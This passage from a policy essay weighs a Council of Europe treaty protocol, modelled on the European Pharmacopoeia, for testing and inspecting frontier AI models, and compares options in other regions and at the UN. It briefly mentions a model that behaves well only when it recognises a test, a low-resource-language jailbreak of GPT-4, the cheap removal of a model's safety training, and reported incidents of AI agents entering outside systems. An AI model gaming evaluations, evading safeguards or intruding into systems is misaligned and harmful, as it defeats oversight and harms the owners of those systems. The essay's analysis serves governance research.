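All the treaty routes require ratification, which takes years, while evaluators revise their tests for frontier models every few months. The Council of Europe solved a similar problem for medicines in the 1960s.

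The European Pharmacopoeia is a collection of quality standards for medicines and their ingredients. A typical entry, called a monograph, describes how a laboratory can confirm that a white powder is paracetamol and sets a limit for each impurity. Eight countries signed the Convention on the Elaboration of a European Pharmacopoeia in 1964, and nearly 40 countries and the EU now belong to it, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. Each member ratified a promise to make the monographs official standards on its territory, so new monographs become binding without further approval from national parliaments.

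The procedure has four steps:

1. Experts from regulators, public laboratories, universities and industry draft or revise a monograph and publish the draft for comment.
2. The European Pharmacopoeia Commission adopts it. Each country sends a delegation with one vote, and technical decisions need the agreement of every delegation that votes.
3. A committee of health officials sets the date on which the new text replaces the old one everywhere, usually about a year later.
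4. Manufacturers have to meet the standard, and national laboratories test samples from the market.

The Commission can move faster in an emergency. In early 2008 contaminated batches of heparin, a blood thinner, harmed patients in the United States and Germany. The contaminant was so similar to heparin that the official tests did not detect it. The Commission rewrote the monographs, and the new tests became binding on 1 August, only months after doctors noticed the problem.

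A similar body for frontier models is a good idea in principle. States would ratify a duty to have developers run the tests on an official list, which a commission of experts would keep current. The Council of Europe is short of money, but the Pharmacopoeia's staff in Strasbourg earn much of their budget by selling reference samples, which laboratories use to check their equipment. An evaluation body could likewise charge developers for access to standard tests.

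Several features of the Pharmacopoeia would not transfer well, though. It publishes its methods in full, and a chemical cannot be trained to pass a test. If an evaluation body published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would become meaningless. The body would have to publish its method but keep the questions secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of its tests.

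Chemists also mostly agree on how to measure purity, and two competent laboratories should get the same result. Evaluators of AI models agree much less about what a test shows. A model that recognises a test and behaves well only during it is a bit like the contaminated heparin, except that evaluators have no settled method for detecting such a model.

The unanimity rule works for medicines because manufacturers want common standards, which let them sell the same product in many countries, so delegations rarely have a reason to block one. But a government would have a strong reason to block a new hacking test that its national developer was about to fail. A commission for frontier models would therefore need majority voting.

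Governments would accept majority voting more easily if the commission's work stayed technical. Experts are well suited to deciding how to measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. Parliaments will want the treaty itself to settle whether a company must then withhold the model, because that is a political decision with large economic effects. It would be sensible to put the consequences in the protocol, where they are hard to change, and the measurements in an annex.

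### Why a fixed compute threshold would age badly

Negotiators may want to define frontier models by the number of operations used to train them, because a number looks precise. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be in the top category. California's 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26.

The trouble is that developers keep improving their algorithms. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that gains in algorithmic efficiency reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability about sixfold every year. Suppose a certain dangerous ability requires 10^26 operations on the day negotiators agree on their text, and the protocol then takes three years to enter into force, as the cloning protocol did. By then a developer could reach the same ability with

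10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23

operations. That is less than a twentieth of even the EU's lower threshold. At this rate the model would fall below 10^25 after about 15 months, before most governments had finished translating the treaty and sending it to parliament. The sixfold figure is an average over past models and may not hold, but the threshold would fail at half that speed too, only later.

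A fixed compute threshold will also eventually cover models that are no longer at the frontier. The largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, by Meta's count, so it will always be above the EU's threshold, however ordinary its abilities become.

Compute still has the advantage that developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. A compute threshold is therefore best used as an early warning. A developer that plans to exceed it would have to notify the regulator, and its duties would then depend on the model's capabilities. The threshold should be set in an annex so that experts can lower it every year.

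### An illustrative frontier protocol

Nobody seems to have publicly proposed adding a frontier-model protocol to the AI Convention. In the Call, the President of Finland asks regional organisations for common standards but does not mention the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes a September conference on putting the treaty's principles into practice and on emerging technologies, but does not mention a protocol.

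The seven clauses below only illustrate what a protocol could contain. Each borrows from an existing law or a published proposal.

1. Covered models. The protocol applies to general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, which is the AI Act's standard. It applies from the start of the main training run and includes models that a developer uses only internally. SB 53 is a partial precedent, since it requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

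2. Testing before release. Each Party prohibits developers from releasing a covered model, or using it widely inside the company, until they have tested it for the risks in the annex. The first list could be the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the release waits for a decision by the national regulator, and the Parties meet. The Call supplies both the mandatory testing and the idea of a meeting.

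3. Independent access. The regulator chooses qualified outside evaluators, and the developer must give them enough access to assess the risks, as the Call asks. This would be stricter than the Code, which leaves the choice to developers. The AI Office's power to demand access to a model under Article 92 of the AI Act is the nearest thing in existing law.

4. Incident reporting. Developers report serious incidents within the Code's deadlines, and regulators share the reports with the other Parties. The duty includes any test in which a model gets into an outside system, even if it does no damage.

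5. Security. Developers protect model weights to a level that rises with the model's abilities. Nevo and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, describe five such levels, the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. The annex would match levels to models.

6. Inspection. A small body of independent experts may visit developers, run its own tests on their secure systems and interview staff in private. Its rights of access follow those of the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee, extended to private companies. Each Party also gives its own regulator the power to halt a release or withdraw a model, as the EU has done in Article 93 of the AI Act.

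7. Technical annex. An expert commission keeps the tests, capability thresholds, security levels and compute figure up to date. Its changes bind every Party six months after adoption. This copies the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose Parties can tighten their limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds majority, without new ratifications and without letting the losing side opt out.

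The seventh clause would be the hardest to negotiate outside the EU. If the EU had 27 votes, as it wants in the Conference, and nine other states joined, it would control 27 of 36 votes and could change the annex alone. Britain and Switzerland would then, in effect, be following EU decisions on frontier models. The Montreal Protocol addresses a similar imbalance by requiring a two-thirds vote to include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The frontier protocol could likewise require a majority of the non-EU Parties.

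The sixth clause would probably deter the most governments from ratifying, because few will want foreign inspectors in a laboratory they consider a strategic asset. One solution is to make inspection optional, as the United Nations did in its rules against torture. Its 1984 convention relied mainly on reports, and a 2002 protocol added visits to places of detention for states willing to accept them. More governments could then accept the other six clauses, but those with the most to hide could refuse inspection.

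## Whether other regions could copy the model

The Council of Europe could negotiate and run a frontier protocol for Europe. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models asked regional organisations for common standards, and Kenya, Singapore and South Africa were among the countries that joined it, so governments outside Europe may want an equivalent. The African Union (AU), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Organization of American States (OAS) are the obvious bodies to produce one, but each lacks something the Council of Europe could rely on.

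### What the Council of Europe's method depends on

The AI Convention is number 225 in the Council of Europe's treaty series. The Council already had standard wording for signature, ratification and withdrawal, and lawyers who had used it many times. Another region could build a similar treaty office within a few years.

A shared human rights convention with a court takes much longer to build. A region without case law defining words like "appropriate" would have to put more detail into the treaty, though a treaty on frontier models would need that detail in Europe too.

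The Parliamentary Assembly asked for a treaty early on, and its members also sit in the national parliaments that vote on ratification. The Council of Europe also has experienced monitoring staff and member states that are used to outside review. Getting states used to review is probably the hardest of these conditions to copy. An organisation can hire inspectors, but European governments took decades to get used to letting them into prisons.

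| Condition | African Union | ASEAN | Organization of American States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty office | Yes, but members ratify slowly | Small secretariat in Jakarta | Yes, with a long record |
| Human rights convention and court | Both, but few states let individuals sue | Non-binding declaration, no court | Both, but without the United States and Canada |
| Parliamentary assembly | Advisory | Advisory | None |
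| Monitoring staff | Human rights commission, voluntary reviews of governance | Mostly economic | Human rights commission, expert bodies on corruption and violence against women |
| Members used to outside review | Partly | Least of the three | Partly |

Hoxtell describes a layered system, with the treaty for principles, the AI Act for detailed rules and HUDERIA for assessments, and suggests that other regions might copy it. But the detailed rules need a body that can legislate for several countries at once. Europe has the EU for this, and few other regions have an equivalent. A region that copied only the treaty would be copying the layer that covers frontier models least.

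### The African Union and the Malabo Convention

The 55-member AU already has a digital treaty, the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection. It is usually called the Malabo Convention, after the city in Equatorial Guinea where the AU adopted it in June 2014. Its history is the best guide to how an African treaty on AI might fare. Officials drafted it in 2011, and it entered into force on 8 June 2023, 30 days after Mauritania became the 15th country to ratify it, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force*.

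The high threshold explains only part of the delay. Senegal was the first country to ratify the Malabo Convention, in August 2016, and Ghana was the fifth, in June 2019 (African Union, 2024). Even if the convention had needed only five ratifications, as the AI Convention does, it would have taken five years to enter into force.

The Malabo Convention had 16 ratifications in July 2024 and still had 16 in October 2025, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025). The Youth Democracy Cohort (2026), which campaigns for ratification, gives a figure of 20 for 2026. Most of the larger economies have not ratified it. In July 2024, Nigeria and South Africa had signed without ratifying, while Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya and Morocco had not signed. Kenya's cabinet approved the treaty in 2025, but the National Assembly still has to vote,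 according to Citizen Digital's *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*.

Chatham House blames the treaty's structure. The treaty combines electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity, although African countries have generally passed separate laws on the last two. A government that dislikes one part has to reject the whole treaty. A treaty on frontier AI could avoid this problem by covering only that subject.

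But African governments are slow to ratify other kinds of treaty too. The African Union adopted a protocol on the right to a nationality in February 2024, and no state had ratified it by November 2026, according to *ACHPR89* (2026), an update from the Geneva human rights organisation ISHR.

On AI itself, the AU has relied on strategies and declarations. Its Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 covers 2025 to 2030, according to the OECD's database entry, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). In the foreword to the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), the commissioner responsible urges countries to incorporate the strategy into their own policies, but they have no duty to do so. Yilma and Wodajo, in *Strategy as Governance*, find that recent African AI policies put considerable emphasis on the technology's opportunities. This is understandable, since many African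 governments worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

The AU and its members have taken several further steps since then:

- In April 2025, 49 African countries endorsed a declaration on AI at a summit in Kigali, according to The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI governance landscape*.
- In February 2026 the AU Commission signed an agreement with Google on AI, digital and cloud infrastructure, the African Union (2026) announced.
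- In April 2026 the AU's Peace and Security Council adopted a communiqué on AI governance, peace and security (Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

The agreement with Google could make a treaty on frontier models more awkward, because the AU Commission would depend on infrastructure from a company the treaty would regulate. The communiqué points to an advantage over the Council of Europe, which is that an African treaty could cover military uses of frontier models because the AU has no equivalent rule excluding national defence from its work.

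A model law may be quicker than a treaty. The Pan-African Parliament, the AU's advisory assembly, drafts model laws that national parliaments can adapt and pass without ratifying anything. In August 2026 it launched three, on gender equality, labour migration and soil management, according to MyJoyOnline. Tafanana Zhou, a member from Zimbabwe, has urged it to write one on AI, though mainly to expand the technology's use (Maponga, in *Zim legislator urges PAP to develop AI model law*). But any parliament could drop the clause on testing and keep the rest.

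An African frontier treaty should not rely much on the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. Individuals can sue there only if their government has separately agreed to allow it, and Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Rwanda, Tanzania and Tunisia have all withdrawn that permission. Governments that lose also often fail to comply. *The Pan-African Parliament's Model Law on Implementation* (Clément and Murray, 2025) describes a model law as the "missing link" in getting states to carry out the Court's judgments.

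### ASEAN's voluntary guides and its binding trade agreement

ASEAN's 11 members make decisions by consensus, a principle in its charter, and traditionally avoid interfering in each other's affairs. Their work on AI began with guidance. In *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, ASEAN's Secretary-General lists a guide on AI governance and ethics from February 2024, and an expanded guide and a "Responsible AI Roadmap" from January 2025 (Kao, 2025). Kao calls the first guide a "baseline standard", but governments are not required to follow it.

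The ASEAN AI Safety Network is closer to frontier safety. Heads of government created it in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 through a declaration (ASEAN, 2025). It will share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards on a voluntary and non-binding basis, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. In January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). The declaration left ministers to find long-term funding.

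A voluntary network can still be useful. For example, staff at Singapore's AI safety institute could train evaluators from countries that have no such institute. However, the network cannot make a developer hand over a model.

ASEAN finds it easier to make binding commitments on trade. On 14 November 2026 its members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which covers data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It is the group's first standalone binding agreement on the digital economy and takes effect 180 days after signing (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). ASEAN began negotiating in September 2023, almost a year and a half after the Council of Europe, but its agreement would take effect in mid-May 2027, only about six weeks after the earliest possible start for the AI Convention.

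The rules on AI in ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) are probably modest. The *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) placed AI among "emerging topics", where the aim was for regulators to cooperate on standards. The stated aims did not include duties on developers.

The agreement's structure is more promising. Countries that are ready can start a project together and let others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Cepeda that this lets ASEAN move faster than "the slowest member". Singapore, Malaysia and one or two others could similarly agree on common tests for frontier models, if the rest did not object. A trade agreement might also work better than a human rights treaty. In the review by Hoffman and colleagues, only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims.

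Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027 and wants to bring the region's approaches to AI governance closer together (Goh, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*, 2026). It has also proposed a UN framework for global AI safeguards (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). In February 2026 ASEAN Parliamentarians for Human Rights, a network of the region's lawmakers, called for binding and enforceable rules, not only coordination, and published a model law, *AI & Human Rights* (2026). But the model law mainly covers surveillance, discrimination, deepfakes and elections.

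ASEAN's agreement on smoke haze shows how little a regional treaty can do without the country where the problem starts. Members signed it in 2002 because smoke from forest and peat fires, most of them in Indonesia, was drifting over their cities. Indonesia did not ratify it until 2014. An ASEAN treaty on frontier AI models would have a harder version of this problem, because the leading developers are based in countries outside ASEAN.

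### The Inter-American system and Latin America's joint work

On paper, the Organization of American States (OAS) comes closest to the Council of Europe. The American Convention on Human Rights dates from 1969, and about 20 states accept the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court in San José, Costa Rica. Expert bodies check how states carry out the OAS treaties on corruption and violence against women, much as GRECO and GREVIO do in Europe.

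The Inter-American Court may be better suited to frontier risks than the Strasbourg Court. OAS members and some OAS bodies can ask it for an advisory opinion on a general question, without waiting for a victim to bring a case. In a 2017 opinion on the environment, the Court found that a state can be responsible for harm to people abroad if it effectively controls the activity that causes the harm. The Strasbourg Court declined to take a similar step on climate change in *Duarte Agostinho*. In July 2025 the Inter-American Court issued an opinion on states' duties in the climate emergency, and a member government could ask it for a similar opinion on advanced AI. That opinion would guide national courts, although it would not bind states as a judgment does.

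The Organization of American States (OAS) includes the United States, where most leading AI developers are based. But the Inter-American Court can't rule against the United States, because it signed the American Convention on Human Rights in 1977 and never ratified it. Canada never signed the convention. The United States also pays about half of the OAS's regular budget, so the organisation is unlikely to adopt rules on frontier models that Washington opposes.

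The Organization of American States has a non-binding framework on data governance and AI but no AI treaty. Latin American governments have done much of their joint work on AI outside the organization. In October 2023 they adopted a declaration on ethical AI in Santiago, with support from UNESCO and the regional development bank CAF, and a year later they agreed on a roadmap in Montevideo, but neither document is binding.

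In February 2026 Chile launched Latam-GPT, a language model built with help from institutions across Latin America. It is well behind the frontier, but working on it gives local researchers some of the skills evaluators need. Binding rules in the region are still national, such as the detailed regulations Peru issued in September 2025 under its AI law.

### Joining the Council of Europe's treaty instead

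Governments outside Europe can also join the AI Convention, though the procedure depends on whether they helped negotiate it. The eleven non-member states that did may sign at any time. Five have signed, leaving Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. The four Latin American countries in that group could join the Convention long before the OAS produced a treaty.

No African or Southeast Asian government took part in the negotiations, so each would need an invitation under Article 31. For Ghana, one of the countries that Hoxtell names as interested in observer status, the procedure would be:

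1. Ghana waits until the treaty enters into force, in April 2027 at the earliest.
2. The Committee of Ministers consults the Parties, and every one of them must consent, including the EU and any Party outside Europe.
3. The Committee votes. The invitation needs a two-thirds majority and the support of every Party with a seat there.
4. Ghana completes its own procedures and deposits its accession, and the treaty binds it after the usual three-month wait.

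With five Parties, five countries could refuse Ghana's application to join, and that number would rise to 21 if all the signatories ratified. Countries that expect opposition therefore have a reason to apply early.

The Council of Europe has tried to attract such countries. Its human rights director discussed the treaty with the African Union in November 2024. Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador and South Korea have also shown interest in becoming observers. Observers may attend the Council of Europe's AI committee, but that status would not give these countries the right to sign the treaty.

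The earlier Convention on Cybercrime is an encouraging precedent. Morocco joined it in 2018 and Nigeria in 2022, yet neither had ratified the African Union's Malabo Convention by July 2024. The Council of Europe and the EU also paid for training for police and judges in many of the countries that joined, and practical help of this kind can make a distant treaty more attractive than a regional one without it.

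#### Why Canada, Japan and Uruguay signed

Canada and Japan signed the Council of Europe's treaty on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. Both are long-standing observers at the Council and had joined its cybercrime convention. They had also argued for a flexible text, and once they got one, they had little reason to stay out. Canada's AI bill had lapsed a month earlier when Parliament's session ended, so signing let it show some commitment without a national law. That May, Japan passed an AI law that relies mostly on cooperation and contains no penalties for companies, an approach the treaty allows.

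Uruguay followed on 2 September 2025, after the treaty committee had made outreach to Latin America and Africa a priority. The country already knew the Council of Europe, having become the first non-European country to join its data protection convention in 2013. Hoxtell sees the AI Convention as a useful starting point for countries with little experience regulating AI, because it offers guidance and legitimacy without heavy administrative costs. Those costs are low partly because the convention requires so little. A frontier protocol with tests and inspections would be a much bigger commitment for a country of 3.5 million people.

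#### What non-members pay and what say they have

Under Article 23, Parties outside the Council of Europe must help pay for the Conference of the Parties. Each agrees its contribution with the Committee of Ministers, and the treaty gives no figure. A poor country would want to settle the amount before it joined.

According to Hoxtell, non-members of the Council of Europe get equal rights in the Conference of the Parties, though the EU's demand for 27 votes could weaken that equality in practice. They can also veto amendments but have no seat on the Committee of Ministers. Canada could therefore spend two years negotiating a frontier protocol and have no vote on the final text, only a choice whether to ratify it.

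### The arguments for and against regional standards

Few countries can evaluate frontier models alone, which is the strongest practical argument for regional standards. Countries in a region can share one team of specialists and one set of secure computers, which gives smaller members access to skills they could not afford on their own. Countries with similar laws can also agree more easily on what a regulator may demand and how companies can appeal.

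Countries can also bargain better as a region than separately. Suppose extra tests would cost a developer $15 million, and each country brings in $3 million a year. If one country demands the tests alone, the developer will probably leave. If ten such countries demand the same tests, the developer has a reason to comply, because together they bring in $30 million a year. This works only if the countries stay united, because the developer can offer early access or a new data centre to whichever government drops the demand first.

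The main argument against copying the model in other regions is that they could produce conflicting sets of rules. A developer might have to run three versions of the same hacking test for three regulators, which would use up its safety staff's time without producing new information. Rules already differ within regions. In Southeast Asia, Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025, while Singapore still relies mainly on voluntary frameworks.

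Regions could avoid most of this duplication by accepting each other's test results and adding only the tests that others miss, such as those in local languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and got around GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but African and Southeast Asian evaluators are still better placed to find such gaps than a team in London or Brussels.

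The lack of leverage is harder to fix. No leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Africa or Southeast Asia, so a treaty there could not control how a company trains a model or what it does with one before release. It could still set conditions for selling models in the region and supplying them to governments. Some countries also host data centres. Malaysia, for example, has a large cluster in Johor, near Singapore, and could require safety measures from anyone who trains or runs frontier models there.

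Latin America faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In 1967 its governments opened the Treaty of Tlatelolco for signature, which bans nuclear weapons from the region, although none of them had any. By 1979 all five recognised nuclear powers had ratified an attached protocol, promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. A regional treaty on frontier AI could include a similar protocol, in which the developers' home states promised to make companies give the region's evaluators access to a model before it went on sale there.

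The nuclear powers gave up little in Latin America, however, and a developer would give up more by granting access to an unreleased model. Southeast Asia's experience is also less encouraging. ASEAN governments signed their own nuclear-free treaty in 1995, and for decades none of the five nuclear powers would sign its protocol.

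## Where a regional treaty is weaker than global rules

Europe has more AI developers than Africa or Southeast Asia, but few of the leading ones. A treaty obliges each Party to control what happens on its own territory, so even if all 46 Council of Europe members ratified a strict frontier protocol, it would directly cover only a small part of the industry.

### How much of the industry is in the 46 member states

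Computing power is the easiest part to estimate. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues collected data on some 500 AI supercomputers and found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. The Council of Europe's members shared the remaining 10% with Japan, India, the Gulf states and everyone else. The data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners are secretive, so the split could be off by several points, but an error of that size would still leave Europe with a small share.

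The figures for developers are similar. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", so three probably overstates the number of European frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are Chinese. Mistral, in Paris, is the only independent European company that regularly competes with them.

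Google DeepMind makes the estimate less certain. It belongs to an American company, but its head office is in London, and many of the people who build Google's Gemini models work there. British law could require tests at that office and let inspectors interview staff. Google could respond by moving the sensitive work to California, where British inspectors have no powers. OpenAI and Anthropic also employ researchers in London and Zurich, who might at least report dangerous practices to a European regulator if the law protected them.

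Europe's strongest source of leverage may be ASML, a Dutch company that is the only manufacturer of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced AI chips. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure. In theory, European governments could make further sales depend on safety rules for whoever ends up using the chips. But that would mean threatening the United States, their main military ally, which also controls some of the technology inside the machines. Companies could also keep using the chips they already own.

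### Conditions on selling into the region

European governments have more influence over foreign developers because they govern those developers' customers than because they host their operations. They can bar a company from selling its model until it meets their rules. The Council of Europe's 46 member states have about 675 million people, many of them in rich countries, so few developers would readily give up selling there.

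In a video message to a November 2026 summit in Barbados, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and that this had to be "a condition of the sale". A country of fewer than 300,000 people could hardly impose that condition alone on a frontier developer, but Europe perhaps could.

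*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2020) argues that EU market rules spread worldwide under certain conditions, one of which is that companies find it impractical to make a separate product for Europe. Frontier models only partly meet this condition. A company trains a model once for the whole world, so if Europe requires a test for hacking ability, other governments can ask for the results. But the company can decide country by country where to offer the finished model.

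A region can most easily get foreign developers to comply when compliance is cheap. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and within a month OpenAI had added privacy notices and an age check to restore access. A safety rule could cost far more. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, a quarter of it in Europe. If a rule delays a new model by three months in Europe alone, the company loses at most $625 million in sales. If the rule requires the same delay worldwide, the company could lose up to $2.5 billion, as much as it would lose by leaving Europe for a year. Europe can therefore probably get test results and safeguards from foreign companies, but it has much less power to make them delay their models worldwide.

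Companies are also willing to release products late in Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American launch. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 but kept it out of the EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland until the end of February 2025. Privacy and competition law caused more of these delays than safety rules did. A delay gives a regulator time to study a model, but it does not protect Europeans from criminals elsewhere who use the model to attack European computers. It may even make things worse, since European hospitals and banks could not use the model to find and fix their weaknesses first.

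Sales conditions are even less effective for models that companies do not sell. If a laboratory in San Francisco uses its best model only for its own research, European regulators have no sale to block. It would be worth trying to make companies disclose information about all their internal models before they can sell any product. But each company would still decide what to disclose, and inspectors could not visit the laboratory to check.

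Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder still for a regional treaty to control. European governments can stop local companies from selling such a model and order websites in the region to remove it, but they cannot recall copies already downloaded. Users may also remove the original developer's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. A government could prevent the spread only by stopping the weights from being published. Several leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and a European treaty would have no direct authority over their decisions to publish.

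The United States can also retaliate. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules hurt American technology companies. A European government that blocked a popular American model would have to weigh the safety benefit against the risk to its car or drug exports, and 46 governments are unlikely to judge that trade-off the same way.

### Racing, harm across borders and checks between rivals

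Rules for only some developers still do some good. Suppose five companies develop frontier models, and each has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%.

If a regional treaty halves the risk at one company, the total falls to

1 − (0.98^4 × 0.99) ≈ 8.7%.

If a global agreement halves the risk at all five, it falls to

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%.

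Covering one company in five brings about a fifth of the benefit, provided that the other four carry on as before.

Developers may oppose a regional treaty that doesn't bind their competitors, because they are racing each other. Suppose two equally good companies each have a 50% chance of releasing the next major model first. If only one of them must spend three months on outside tests, its chance might drop to 30%. If both must, each still has a 50% chance. A developer could therefore sincerely support a common rule but oppose the same rule when it applies only to itself.

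*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between teams to build advanced AI. Teams in the model take more risks when they have more rivals and when they mind more if a rival wins. The danger can also grow when teams know more about each other's progress, which is a warning for any regional treaty that relies on transparency. If European rules made developers publish their test results but did not limit the race, a company that saw it was slightly behind might cut corners on safety to catch up.

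Some of the companies are asking for common limits. Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (1 December 2026) reported that OpenAI wants limits on the power of superintelligent AI, and that Anthropic wants developers to pace frontier work with safety measures. The heads of Nvidia and Meta would rather continue development at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A European treaty could not settle this disagreement, since all four companies are American.

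Harm from frontier models already crosses borders. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, discusses the July break-in by OpenAI models at Hugging Face, which he calls a Franco-American platform. He adds that it would be naive to assume governments know about every incident. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Neither France nor Australia can check how a developer in California isolates its future tests.

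Separate regional rules could cause worse problems than duplicated tests. Oweke argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* that the current patchwork of AI standards can both create and worsen harm across borders, and that a central coordinating body could help. For example, two regions might define a serious incident differently, so a company reports a near miss in one but not in the other.

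Checking a rival's behaviour is harder than coordinating with a neighbour. If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, each would fear that the other had a hidden data centre. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, describes one way to check:

1. AI chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are training.
2. The developer keeps records of the training run, which inspectors can compare with the saved copies.
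3. Governments track the chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The scheme needs the cooperation of the countries that own the chips and the companies that design and make them. European governments could help through ASML, or offer neutral inspectors whom the United States and China might both accept. But the inspectors could do nothing if both countries refused access to their chips.

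### What the United States opposes and what it does

The United States signed the AI Convention under President Joe Biden but has not ratified it, and its government has since become openly hostile to international rules. In February 2026 the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

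The Trump administration would rather spread American standards by exporting American technology. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* traces this preference to the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which criticized "burdensome regulations" and growing Chinese influence in international bodies. If most countries run American models on American chips, American companies and officials will settle many safety questions before any treaty does. In September 2026, Trump also brought top AI executives together to sign an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times.

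Yet the same government controls the release of frontier models at home. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how this happened. An executive order in June created a voluntary scheme that lets the government see top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that this was not licensing. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

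In effect, the US government has used a power that European governments can only discuss putting in a protocol. It objects much more to other governments having a say over American companies than to control itself, so an agreement might interest it more if each country enforced the rules on its own developers. The drawback for everyone else is that the US can impose export controls without publishing a test or threshold, and European customers had no say when the Commerce Department acted.

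### China's absence from Strasbourg

China took no part in negotiating the AI Convention, and some negotiators saw its absence as an advantage. Hoxtell found that the Biden administration wanted like-minded democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, and that the treaty could serve as a tool in the contest with rivals such as China. That approach made sense for a treaty about surveillance and democratic institutions, but it nearly disqualifies the treaty as a model for frontier safety, because a country will not be persuaded to open its laboratories by a treaty that its rivals regard as a tool against it.

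Like Ghana, China could join the convention only by invitation, and it would have to accept commitments on democracy that its government has no intention of keeping. It is more comfortable at the UN, where its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that countries should cooperate more closely and give development and security equal weight (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai.

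Since August 2023, China has also required a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. These assessments largely concern political content and do little about models that a company does not release. Still, both main powers accept that a government may examine a model before the public gets it. The principle behind mandatory testing is therefore less foreign to them than their speeches suggest.

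After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has since said that the dialogue has started, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The channel sets no rules for developers, but it connects the governments of the countries that host about 90% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data, which no Council of Europe treaty currently does.

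### The UN's work on frontier AI

The General Assembly set up two permanent processes in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a place to discuss it.

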